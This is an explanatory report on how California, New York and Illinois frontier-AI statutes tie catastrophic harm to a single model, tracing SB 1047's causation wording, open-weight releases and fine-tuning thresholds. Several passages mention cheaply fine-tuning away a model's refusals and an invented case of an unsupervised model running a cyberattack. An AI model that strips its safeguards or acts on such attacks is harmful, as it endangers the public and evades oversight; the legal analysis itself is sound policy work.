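# Attributing Catastrophic Harm to a Single Frontier Model in US State AI Statutes

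## What the statutes regulate and what it means for causes to combine

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, the most powerful AI models, which only a few companies have the money to train. All three laws use the term "catastrophic risk", which roughly means the risk that one company's model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property loss, in certain kinds of incident. This definition is easier to apply when a disaster involves only one model. But a person can use models from several companies at once, along with software that has no AI in it. If several of these tools help to produce a disaster, whose model caused it for the purposes of these laws?

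The answer affects the duties that the company behind the model owes to the state. It will not settle who compensates the victims, because none of the three acts lets a private person sue outside their whistleblower protections, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains. The largest companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and every company that trains a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has happened. A company may therefore have to form a view on causation within days, before anyone has pieced together which model did what. Failure to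 report can cost a large company up to $1 million in any of the three states, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

### The four texts and their status

The causation wording runs through four bills. Only SB 53 is in force in December 2026.

- **SB 1047 (California, 2024).** The legislature passed this bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so it never became law. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53.
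- **The RAISE Act (New York, 2025, replaced in 2026).** The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- **SB 53 (California, 2025).** Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.
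- **SB 315 (Illinois, 2026).** Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor start a year later.

In New York, "the RAISE Act" can mean either of two quite different texts. Hochul signed the first on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted at the time that the agreed revisions were not yet in the enacted text. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with one whose definitions are taken almost word for word from SB 53. The older text used the term "critical harm", as SB 1047 did, and had its own test of causation.

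SB 1047 failed, but both SB 53 and the first RAISE Act grew out of it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions of SB 1047 that California left out of SB 53: a mandatory way to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, and fines tied to the cost of computing. Illinois has since revived the audit requirement.

The federal government could still block these statutes. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California acts as likely targets. Crowell & Moring says it is unclear whether an agency could override state laws without clear authority from Congress. New York is still preparing to enforce its act. Its attorney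 general, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that a separate state office had opened registration for large developers.

### What a frontier model is

The enacted laws base their definitions on the *foundation model*, an AI model that is trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The term covers a model that can write software, translate a contract and summarise a patient's notes, but not a program that only reads number plates.

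A foundation model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The total number of calculations this takes is the *training compute*. The three laws define a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A processor performing a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 30,000 such processors would need between five and six weeks.

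Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above the threshold in July 2026, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, incidents involving two or more frontier models will become much easier to imagine. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, so some models meet the European threshold but not the American one.

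*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on much less data, to give it a skill or change how it behaves. It can also remove safeguards, such as a model's refusal of dangerous requests. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the developer's own fine-tuning toward the total number of computing operations. A company that uses 8×10^25 operations for the first training run and 3×10^25 for later training therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1×10^26, although neither stage alone would reach the threshold. The rule is harder to apply when an outsider does the later training, because the text refers to changes that "the developer" makes.

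The duties do not apply to models below the threshold. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models but do not require it. In its SB 53 findings, California's legislature accepted that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

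### Open weights, agents and the people around a model

Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and have customers send requests over the internet. The company can refuse a request, record it, or cut off a customer. With an *open-weight* model, the company publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it and pass it on. The company cannot recall the copies and usually doesn't know how people use them. The enacted laws count both as deployment, which they define as making a frontier model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

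An *agent* is a model inside a program that lets it act. Someone gives the model a goal, and it proposes a step, such as opening a web page or running code. The program carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. This can go on for hours without a person approving anything. In an *agent pipeline*, several models and tools pass work along a chain. An online shop might use one company's model to sort complaints, another company's model to decide on refunds, and an ordinary payment program to send the money. If the shop refunds the same customer forty times, the faulty link may take a while to find. There may also be no faulty link, because each part could have correctly handled what the previous part passed to it.

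The *developer* trains the model. The *deployer*, in everyday usage, builds it into a product for others, as a bank does when it uses another company's model to run an assistant on its website. The *user* types the request or starts the agent. One firm can be all three, but the statutes place their duties on the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, host, deploy or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers under New York's act. The word "deploy" can be confusing here, because in the statutes it refers to something a developer does with its own model. Most people would call the bank the deployer, but it has no duties under these statutes. It may have many under other law, and New York's act expressly leaves those unchanged.

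### How causes combine

Lawyers had to sort out tangled causes long before there were AI models, and the drafters of these bills borrowed some of the vocabulary.

A *but-for cause* is something without which the harm would not have happened. If a shop assistant unplugs the freezer to charge a phone and the ice cream melts overnight, unplugging the freezer is a but-for cause, because the ice cream would otherwise have stayed frozen. Many other things also meet this test, including the electrician's decision to fit only one socket in that corner.

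In law, a *substantial factor* is a cause whose part in the harm was more than trivial or remote. If a burst pipe sends a thousand litres of water into a cellar and an overwatered plant upstairs adds a cupful, only the pipe is a substantial factor in the flood. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 used this phrase.

An *intervening actor* is someone whose own act comes between the first person's conduct and the harm. Sometimes that act breaks the chain of causation, and the first person no longer counts as a legal cause. If a builder leaves a ladder against a house overnight and a burglar climbs it, whether the builder bears some responsibility tends to depend on how foreseeable the burglary was and how much weight the law gives to the burglar's free and deliberate choice.

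The but-for test gives an awkward result when two causes are each sufficient alone. Suppose two cooks, neither aware of the other, each add enough salt to a pot of soup to ruin it. If either cook had added no salt, the other's salt would still have ruined the soup, so neither is a but-for cause. Almost nobody accepts that result, and lawyers generally treat both cooks as causes. Cases like this are one of the main reasons for having other tests of causation.

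Real combinations are often less clear-cut than the soup example. If two people lift a piano and drop it on a car, each is a but-for cause of the damage, because neither could have lifted the piano alone. But suppose five people push a parked van into a river when any three could have done it. No single pusher was necessary or sufficient, yet each contributed in the ordinary sense of the word. A similar puzzle arises when a contribution is easy to replace. If the first house had no ladder, the burglar might have found one next door, so whether the first ladder made any difference depends on a guess about what the burglar would have done without it.

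All these tests look back at a harm that has already happened, but under the statutes a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of future harm. A developer has to assess before release what harm its model might contribute to, then assess after an incident what harm it did contribute to, and the two assessments may differ.

Under all three enacted laws, the deaths or losses must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. A risk must meet both conditions, the scale of harm and the listed conduct, under each statute, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, although the summaries by Future of Privacy Forum and Crowell & Moring present them as alternatives.

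### An invented case: the attack on the payment firms

Suppose a criminal group attacks several payment firms, which move money between shops, customers and banks. It uses three AI models, each from a different developer, and one ordinary tool.

| Component | What it is | Part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | A frontier model | The group plans the attack with it |
| Model B | A frontier model from a different developer | The group writes software with it |
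| Model C | An open-weight foundation model, trained with 4×10^25 operations and later fine-tuned by a third party | Runs the attack, with nobody supervising it |
| Scanning tool | Publicly available software, not an AI model | Model C uses it during the attack |

The third party's fine-tuning of model C took very little computing, so the total stays far below 10^26. Nobody is killed or injured, and the loss comes to $1.2 billion.

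## SB 1047 in 2024: how the causation wording changed from draft to draft

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first of the four bills, on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists eleven later versions, the last dated 3 September. The causation wording, which ties a model to a disaster, changed at least three times between April and August.

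| Version in 2024 | What tied the model to the harm |
|---|---|
| 8 April | A capability to enable harms "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" |
| 5 June | The same, but without access to a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption" |
| 18 June (committee amendments) | Harms "caused or enabled by" a covered model |
| 22 August | Harms "caused or materially enabled by" a covered model |

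The bill called the models it regulated "covered models". From 5 June, a model counted as one only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million.

### A comparison with a world without the model

The early drafts regulated what a model could do, whether or not anyone had yet done harm with it. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as it stood on 8 April, the main question was whether a covered model had a "hazardous capability". The drafters listed four kinds of harm:

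- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable one of these harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. Developers had to hold back a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use such a capability to cause one of the harms.

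The test compares the same people pursuing the same aim with and without the model. For example, a group might need twelve months to prepare an attack on a power grid using textbooks, search engines and ordinary software, but only four months with the model. Someone would have to decide whether saving eight months is significant, because the drafters did not define that word. If the model only provides information that a search engine finds in seconds, the group needs twelve months either way and the model has no hazardous capability.

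Because the April draft said "without access to *a* covered model", the comparison was with a world that had no covered models. Suppose two companies sold covered models that would help a group equally well with an attack. Removing one model would not delay the group, because it could switch to the other, but removing both would make the attack much harder. Under the April wording, both models would therefore have had a hazardous capability, and neither company could have excused itself by pointing to the other.

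The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) changed which models the comparison excluded. A "limited duty exemption" freed a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could give reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The new wording excluded only the covered models that did not qualify for this exemption. The comparison therefore assumed that attackers could still use exempt models, and any help those models could give counted as help the attackers would have had anyway.

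The June version's comparison with exempt models let the baseline move. If each new covered model saves the group in the earlier example one month more than the last, the first model cuts its time from twelve months to eleven. If nobody considers one month significant, that model is exempt. The second cuts the time to ten months but is compared with eleven, so it may be exempt too. By the eighth model the group needs only four months, and no single step has looked significant. The April wording would have compared the eighth model with the full twelve months. The June version required a margin for safety, which would have slowed the drift but not necessarily stopped it. The definitions were also circular, because a model was exempt if it had no hazardous capability, and whether it had one depended on what exempt models could do.

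Within two weeks, before any of this could cause problems, an Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, partly because developers would have had to assess a model before training it, when there was nothing to test.

### From capability to harms "caused or enabled"

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered the bill on 18 June. Its amendments dropped the term "hazardous capability" and moved the causal test into the definition of "critical harm", which until then had only been a label for the listed harms. A critical harm was now a listed harm "caused or enabled by" a covered model, or by a copy or modified version of one. In its analysis, the committee explained the change as a matter of consistent drafting, since the bill had alternated between the two terms even though the definition of "critical harm" simply referred to that of "hazardous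 capability".

The committee also thought the phrase "significantly more difficult" left too much uncovered. Its example was an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not cover the robot, because its creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it. A stabbing spree would be very unlikely to cause $500 million in damage, but the same reasoning applies to larger harms. If the test is how hard the harm would have been to cause without the model, the bill may not cover a model that caused the damage, because a person could have done the same damage another way.

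Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had never meant the phrase to apply that broadly. They said they wanted to exclude information that a model provides but people can easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore kept the comparison with what is available outside the model for information only, and removed it for everything else.

The remaining wording was very broad. Under a literal reading, a model that helps an attacker write an email to a van-hire company has "enabled" the attack. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had already complained that developers might be liable for uses they could neither foresee nor block, and argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. In July the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still described the bill as a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of being able to "cause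 or enable" a critical harm.

### Anthropic's letter and the word "materially"

On 23 July the AI developer Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if the legislature changed it. Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if defects in its safety and security protocol, the written plan that the bill required for managing risks, had "materially contributed" to it. This would apply even if someone else had partly caused the catastrophe. A protocol would be defective if it fell short of the industry's better practice or any applicable standard. Three states later enacted almost the same phrase as "materially contributed", but in a different role.

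Under Anthropic's proposal, liability would have depended on how much the shortfall in the company's precautions contributed to the harm, rather than how much the model contributed. A developer would have owed nothing for an attack that no sensible precaution would have stopped, even if its model played a large part in it.

Anthropic also disagreed with the view that only the user should be responsible. Courts rightly don't hold a laptop's maker liable when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that a developer, however, can in principle train a model not to take part in destructive behaviour, and so has a duty to investigate and take reasonable measures against catastrophic misuse. This argument is strongest for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, since anyone who downloads the weights can try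 to train the model to stop refusing.

The word "materially" seems to have entered the definition of critical harm with amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August, and it was in the bill by the 22 August version. Anthropic did not ask for it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presented it as a clarification. He explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) would not treat a developer as having caused or materially enabled a harm if the attacker could have managed just as easily alone and access to the model had not helped. The sponsors did not want to override that standard.

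Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), a commentary by a blogger who supported the bill, interpreted "materially enable" to mean a significant contribution that is "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". Mowshowitz thought courts would probably have read plain "enable" the same way. An unsigned explainer, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, predicted that judges would often apply a but-for test, asking whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's activities.

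These explanations lead to much the same result for a single model, but they can lead to different results when there are two. Suppose that attackers get a great deal of help from one company's model, while a rival model that would have helped just as much is on sale at the same price. The attackers could have caused the harm without the first model, so it fails the but-for test even though it helped. If they had chosen the rival, it would have failed the test too. Calvin's explanation does not settle the matter, because it describes a model that is replaceable and gave no help, and this one did help. The April wording would have removed both models from the comparison and covered both. The final wording left the question to judges, who never had to answer it because the bill was vetoed. There is some reason to think they would not have excused the first company on this ground, since "enabled"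 most naturally refers to what the model did in the actual attack.

The drafters also replaced "can" with "will". The June text barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it *can* cause or enable a critical harm. By August, the risk had to be that the model *will* cause or materially enable one, which makes it harder to object to a model because of its abilities alone. The clause on testing procedures still referred to a risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, without "materially", but this probably made little difference because the definition of critical harm already contained that word.

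### The final definition

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), kept four kinds of critical harm but described the model's role in two of them much more precisely.

The first harm was still mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. For this second harm, the model now had to carry out the attack itself or give "precise instructions" for it. General advice on how such attacks work would presumably not have been enough.

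The third kind covered the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight. The model's conduct had to result in death, serious injury, or property damage or loss, and had to be conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Helping or encouraging somebody else's crime could also qualify.

The fourth was a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. Anthropic had asked the legislature to delete it as too vague, but the legislature kept it. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths or injuries that meant.

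Developers had to apply the causal test twice under these definitions. A listed harm counted as a critical harm if *any* covered model had caused or materially enabled it. A developer was then barred from releasing its own model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable such a harm. If two covered models were used in an attack, the harm could qualify through either of them, but each developer was responsible only for its own model.

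Three exclusions narrowed the definition. One excluded harms unless the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled them, which matters mostly when someone else has changed the model. The other two concerned information and other software.

### Information that an ordinary person can find

The June text had excluded harms from information output by a model if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible". The committee that proposed this exclusion admitted that it was imperfect. The exclusion would in effect have given advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that largely shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not address information that is online only because another advanced AI produced it. Wiener promised to keep working on the language.

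The August version was narrower in two ways. The information now had to be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person", and from a source other than a covered model or a version of one. A developer could therefore not defend itself by showing that a rival's covered model would have given the same recipe. For information, the drafters kept a comparison much like April's but excluded every covered model from it. AI models below the threshold did count as outside sources, and Mowshowitz believed that these included every model in existence in August 2024.

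The change did not fully address the committee's second concern. If a covered model generates a dangerous recipe and somebody posts it on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a covered model, even though the recipe came from one.

Calvin explained the "ordinary person" standard with an example from virology. Suppose the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is scattered across obscure public papers that only an expert could find and put together. If a model does this, and someone uses the result to build and release the weapon, the harm counts. It would not count if the model had only repeated instructions that anybody could have found with a search engine.

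A commenter on Mowshowitz's guide objected that this standard would work badly for cyberattacks, because many human experts can already write a computer virus and a model that can do the same adds little. The commenter feared that the bill would in practice outlaw any competent model whose safeguards users can bypass, and suggested exempting anything a human expert could provide, perhaps only for cyberattacks. The commenter thought companies with weak software should fix it, using AI if necessary.

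The reply quoted the exclusion for publicly accessible information. The commenter had already read it and answered that the exclusion was the problem. Ordinary people are not good at writing viruses, the commenter argued, so it would seldom apply to them.

The commenter has a point about the text, but the proposed change would have defeated the bill's purpose. A model is dangerous in the wrong hands largely because it gives expertise to people who have none. If help that an expert could give never counted, a model that turned a thousand amateurs into competent attackers would fall outside the definition. Fearing a near-total ban also means overlooking the bill's other conditions. The harm had to involve mass casualties or about $500 million in damage, and the risk of it had to be unreasonable. Mowshowitz adds that reasonable care, the standard for most of the bill's duties, involves weighing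 costs against benefits.

In the final text, the exclusion protected only the output of information. It did not apply when a model carried out an attack itself, as with the stabbing robot, even if every step of the attack was in a library book.

### A covered model combined with other software

By 22 August the bill also excluded some harms by a covered model "combined with other software, including other models". The drafters evidently saw that a model is often only one part of a larger system, and that its developer should not answer for whatever the rest of the system does. Oddly, though, the exclusion depended on whether the covered model had materially contributed to what the other software was able to do, rather than to the harm itself.

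Suppose criminals have a program that can shut down a water company's pumps, and they connect it to a covered model.

- If the model rewrites the program so that it gets past the company's defences, it has contributed to the program's ability to do harm. The exclusion does not apply.
- If the model only translates the program's menus into Portuguese, its contribution is trivial and the harm is excluded, which seems right.
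- If the program already works perfectly, and the model studies the staff rota and picks a holiday night when nobody will be there to restart the pumps, people may die because of the timing. The model has made a large difference to the harm. Yet the program can do exactly what it could do the day before, so on a literal reading the exclusion applies.

The drafters are unlikely to have wanted that last result, and a court could have avoided it. It could have held that the model and the program were not "combined", a word the bill did not define, if the criminals merely used one after the other. It could have read "ability" to include the ability to do harm on that particular night. The bill also instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. Mowshowitz read the clause in this more natural way, as requiring the model to cause or materially contribute to the event, not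 merely to be part of a larger piece of software.

Still, a developer's lawyers would have had a reasonable argument from the text, and the phrase "including other models" extended that argument to chains of AI models. California later closed this gap in SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that bill's exclusion depends on whether the model materially contributed to the harm itself.

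### The duty to make harm attributable

A causal test is of little use if nobody can tell which model caused the harm. Section 22603(b)(4) of SB 1047 therefore required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that a covered model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, could be "accurately and reliably" attributed to it. Developers had to do this before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, testing or legal compliance. The duty extended to copies and modified versions.

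The bill did not prescribe a method. A developer could have kept records of what its model did for each customer, or built a hidden marker into the model's output. The developer had to do what a reasonable person would do, and only "to the extent reasonably possible". Mowshowitz stressed that this duty did not demand perfection, and contrasted it with AB 3211, a separate proposal that called for 99% reliable watermarks.

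In April the duty had been wider, requiring the developer's safeguards to make actions and harms attributable both to the model and to "any user responsible for those actions". The June amendments removed the reference to the user. This made the duty easier to meet, especially for companies that publish their models' weights and do not know who is running the copies. But the developer no longer had to help identify the person who had used the model.

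Even if every company had complied, the duty would have solved only part of the problem in an attack that used several models. Each developer had to make its own model's actions traceable but did not have to match its records with those of other developers, so the history of an attack might have been split among companies. Records also can't establish how much a model's contribution mattered. They can show that a model wrote 400 lines of an attack program, but not whether the attackers would have succeeded without those lines.

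### What depended on the wording

The penalties that depended on the definition were larger than under any of the acts that followed. The California Legislature's final text would have let the Attorney General sue for a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximums would have been $50 million and then $150 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the three later acts. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and a court order requiring the developer to change or stop what it was doing.

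Even before any harm occurred, the definition determined which risks a developer had to assess and guard against, and which risks could prevent a model's release. If the definition excluded a kind of harm, the risk of that harm could not make a release unlawful, however large it was.

Penalties required a further causal link. After the August amendments, the Attorney General could seek one only if the developer's *violation* had caused death, bodily harm, theft or harm to property, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose model had materially enabled an attack therefore faced no penalty unless its own breach of duty had led to harm or imminent danger. On this point, the bill ended up fairly close to Anthropic's proposal. The legislature also adopted Anthropic's suggestion that the quality of a developer's safety protocol should count in deciding whether it had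 taken reasonable care. Courts could also consider how faithfully the developer had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

The bill voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that passed this liability on to customers. But its section on remedies contained no rule for dividing damages between unrelated companies. Only affiliated companies that had arranged their corporate structure to escape liability were subject to joint and several liability, under which the state can collect the whole sum from any one defendant. If two competitors' models had both materially enabled the same attack, the judge would have had to divide the damages under California's general law.

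## SB 1047 and models changed by someone else

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model that refuses to help with attacks on water systems. Someone downloads a copy and spends an afternoon training it on examples of compliant answers until it stops refusing. A third person then uses the changed copy in an attack. The company built nearly everything the attacker used, but it did not remove the refusals and could not have prevented their removal once the weights were public.

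Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open-weight models of the time in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. SB 1047's drafters had to decide when a changed model stopped being the original developer's responsibility, and they gave four different answers between May and August 2024. The first, in the 16 May version, left the original developer responsible in almost every case. Brookings notes that someone could alter another company's model indefinitely and that company would still be liable.

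### The dispute over open weights

Jeremy Howard (2024), in *Politicians can't change math*, argued that nobody can give an assurance that a published model is harmless, because whoever has the weights can change them. Altering fewer than 0.1% of the weights can transform how a model behaves. Howard compared SB 1047 to a law making microwave manufacturers promise, under penalty of perjury, that their ovens will stay harmless after owners modify them. No manufacturer could promise that, so people would have to take their dinners to a microwaving service. Howard expected that, similarly, only models on companies' own servers would remain.

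Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open-source AI, wrote to Senator Wiener that the maker of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will type a ransom note with it. They wanted each party's responsibility to match its ability to cause or prevent harm, and they doubted that a developer could identify tests good enough to cover every modified version of its model. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that smaller companies have advanced models to work with because bigger companies publish them, and that fewer would do so if they were liable for other people's misuse.

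Together these arguments make a serious case. Holding every developer responsible for misuse burdens those that have published their weights much more, because they can no longer cut off a dangerous customer. If these developers stop publishing, people who used their models harmlessly lose them too.

Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, replied that developers would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, not eliminate it. He wrote that the bill would affect only models more powerful than any yet released, and that people tinkering with published weights at home would have no duties under it. The duty to be able to shut a model down would end once copies had left the developer's possession. In a July letter to two investment firms, Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that victims could already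 sue the developer of a model of any size that contributed to their harm.

Howard suggested instead making developers responsible for how others use a model as long as nobody has changed it. But then $2.50 worth of fine-tuning would end the developer's responsibility. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz objected that any such rule would amount to having no rules for open models, because a developer could add safeguards that anyone can remove and would no longer be responsible once somebody did.

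SB 1047 required less than the guarantee of safety that Howard rightly said no developer can give for a published model. The June drafts required "reasonable assurance", which they defined as less than practical certainty, and the August amendments reduced this to reasonable care. Developers can also learn a good deal before release by trying to remove their own safeguards. The bill's testing rules required them to consider later modifications, and the 5 June version counted a dangerous ability even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

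A developer that found such an ability might not have met the standard of reasonable care by training the model to refuse and then publishing the weights. Brookings accepts that a jury could have seen it that way, which would have made open releases harder, though existing law may already do the same. So the underlying disagreement was about whether some models are too dangerous to publish. Howard thought society has to choose between an assurance of safety and access to models outside the big companies. Wiener wanted to preserve open release in the vast majority of cases, which implies giving it up in a few.

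### The 25% rule of June 2024

Until June, a changed model counted as a "derivative model" unless its maker had trained it entirely independently. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) added a second way out. A model was no longer a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. (Howard described this as changing 25% of the weights, which is a different measure, but the argument does not depend on the figure.)

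Mowshowitz, who had proposed something similar, explained that below the 25% threshold, the first developer had done most of the work of building the model and should bear the consequences. Above it, the model became the fine-tuner's responsibility. Developers that let others fine-tune their models had to give them enough information to work out the threshold, which in practice meant revealing how much computing power the developers had used.

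Because the threshold was a percentage, it rose with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it would have been 2.5×10^26. Someone else could have added 2×10^26 operations of further training, twice the compute criterion for a "covered" model, and the first developer would still have been responsible for the result.

It was also unclear whether anyone became responsible for a model once it had been fine-tuned too heavily to count as a derivative. Such a model still had to meet the ordinary definition of a covered model, which required more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million. A fine-tune of 6×10^25 operations does not reach that level unless the original training also counts. The investor Anjney Midha asked on a16z's podcast whether the cost of the base model should be included, and the June text did not settle the question. If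 the original training did not count, neither the first developer nor the fine-tuner had duties for the model.

### A fixed threshold and a new developer

The 25% rule lasted about two weeks before it was replaced with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations, in amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on 18 June. Anyone who used at least that many operations to fine-tune a covered model created a new covered model and became its developer, with all of a developer's duties. In August the drafters added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A state agency could have adjusted the number of operations from 2027, but the dollar amount could change only with inflation.

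Suppose an original model was trained with 2×10^26 operations and computing power costs $1 million per 10^24 operations. At that price, the bill's two main thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide. For this model, the June rule put the line at 5×10^25 operations.

| Computing power used to fine-tune | Cost | June rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^24 | $5 million | Derivative | Neither, if read literally |
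| 2×10^25 | $20 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| 4×10^25 | $40 million | Derivative | New covered model |
| 6×10^25 | $60 million | No longer a derivative | New covered model |

The third row shows the main effect of the change. A fine-tune of 4×10^25 operations is 20% of the original training, so the first developer would have remained responsible under the early June version. Under the final rule, the fine-tuner is a separate developer. The two thresholds are equal for an original model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations, and for larger models the final rule shifts responsibility after less fine-tuning. The final rule is also easier to apply, because fine-tuners only need to count their own operations.

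In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to members of Congress by the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, Gandhi explained that when fine-tuning costs more than $10 million, the duty to ensure safety rests on the fine-tuner and not on the original developer. That is mostly right, but under the final text the original developer's safety protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a way that might lead to a critical harm.

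People who fine-tuned with less than the threshold amount had no duties as developers. In a letter of 2 August, however, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. Brookings calls this a misreading of the definition of "developer", and the text supports Brookings. A person could create a derivative by modifying a model without becoming a developer.

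The threshold also applied to each fine-tuner separately. Calvin explained that fine-tuners acquired duties only if their own fine-tuning met the threshold, because they might not know how much an open model had already received. If three companies each add 2×10^25 operations, one after another, the model has received 6×10^25 in total, twice the threshold, but none of the three counts as its developer. Calvin expected the common law to stop companies from deliberately splitting up the work, but that would not cover strangers who build on one another's published models without coordinating.

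### Fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million

The first row of the table seems to result from a drafting mistake. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a fine-tuned copy was a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheaper fine-tunes, such as the $2.50 job that removes a model's safeguards. They weren't new covered models either, because that definition also required a cost of more than $10 million.

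The cost condition was not in the committee's June version, nor in the July version that Foley & Lardner summarised. The drafters seem to have added it in August, when they were trying to reassure small companies. It does protect those companies in the definition of a covered model, because a small company that fine-tunes cheaply does not become a developer. But the condition also appears in the definition of a derivative, where it removes the first developer's responsibility for the cheap fine-tune, which nobody seems to have asked for.

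Under the literal reading, very few fine-tuned models count as derivatives. At $1 million per 10^24 operations, only fine-tunes that use between 10^25 and 3×10^25 operations qualify. The *Guide to SB 1047* predicted that 3×10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million by January 2027. At that price, no fine-tune could meet both the cost and compute conditions unless the state agency raised the limit on operations.

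Readers of the bill disagreed about what the clause meant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated its wording. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, described fine-tuned derivatives as needing *at least* 3×10^25 operations, which is the test for a new covered model. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as any copy or modified version. The *Guide to SB 1047* assumed that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million.

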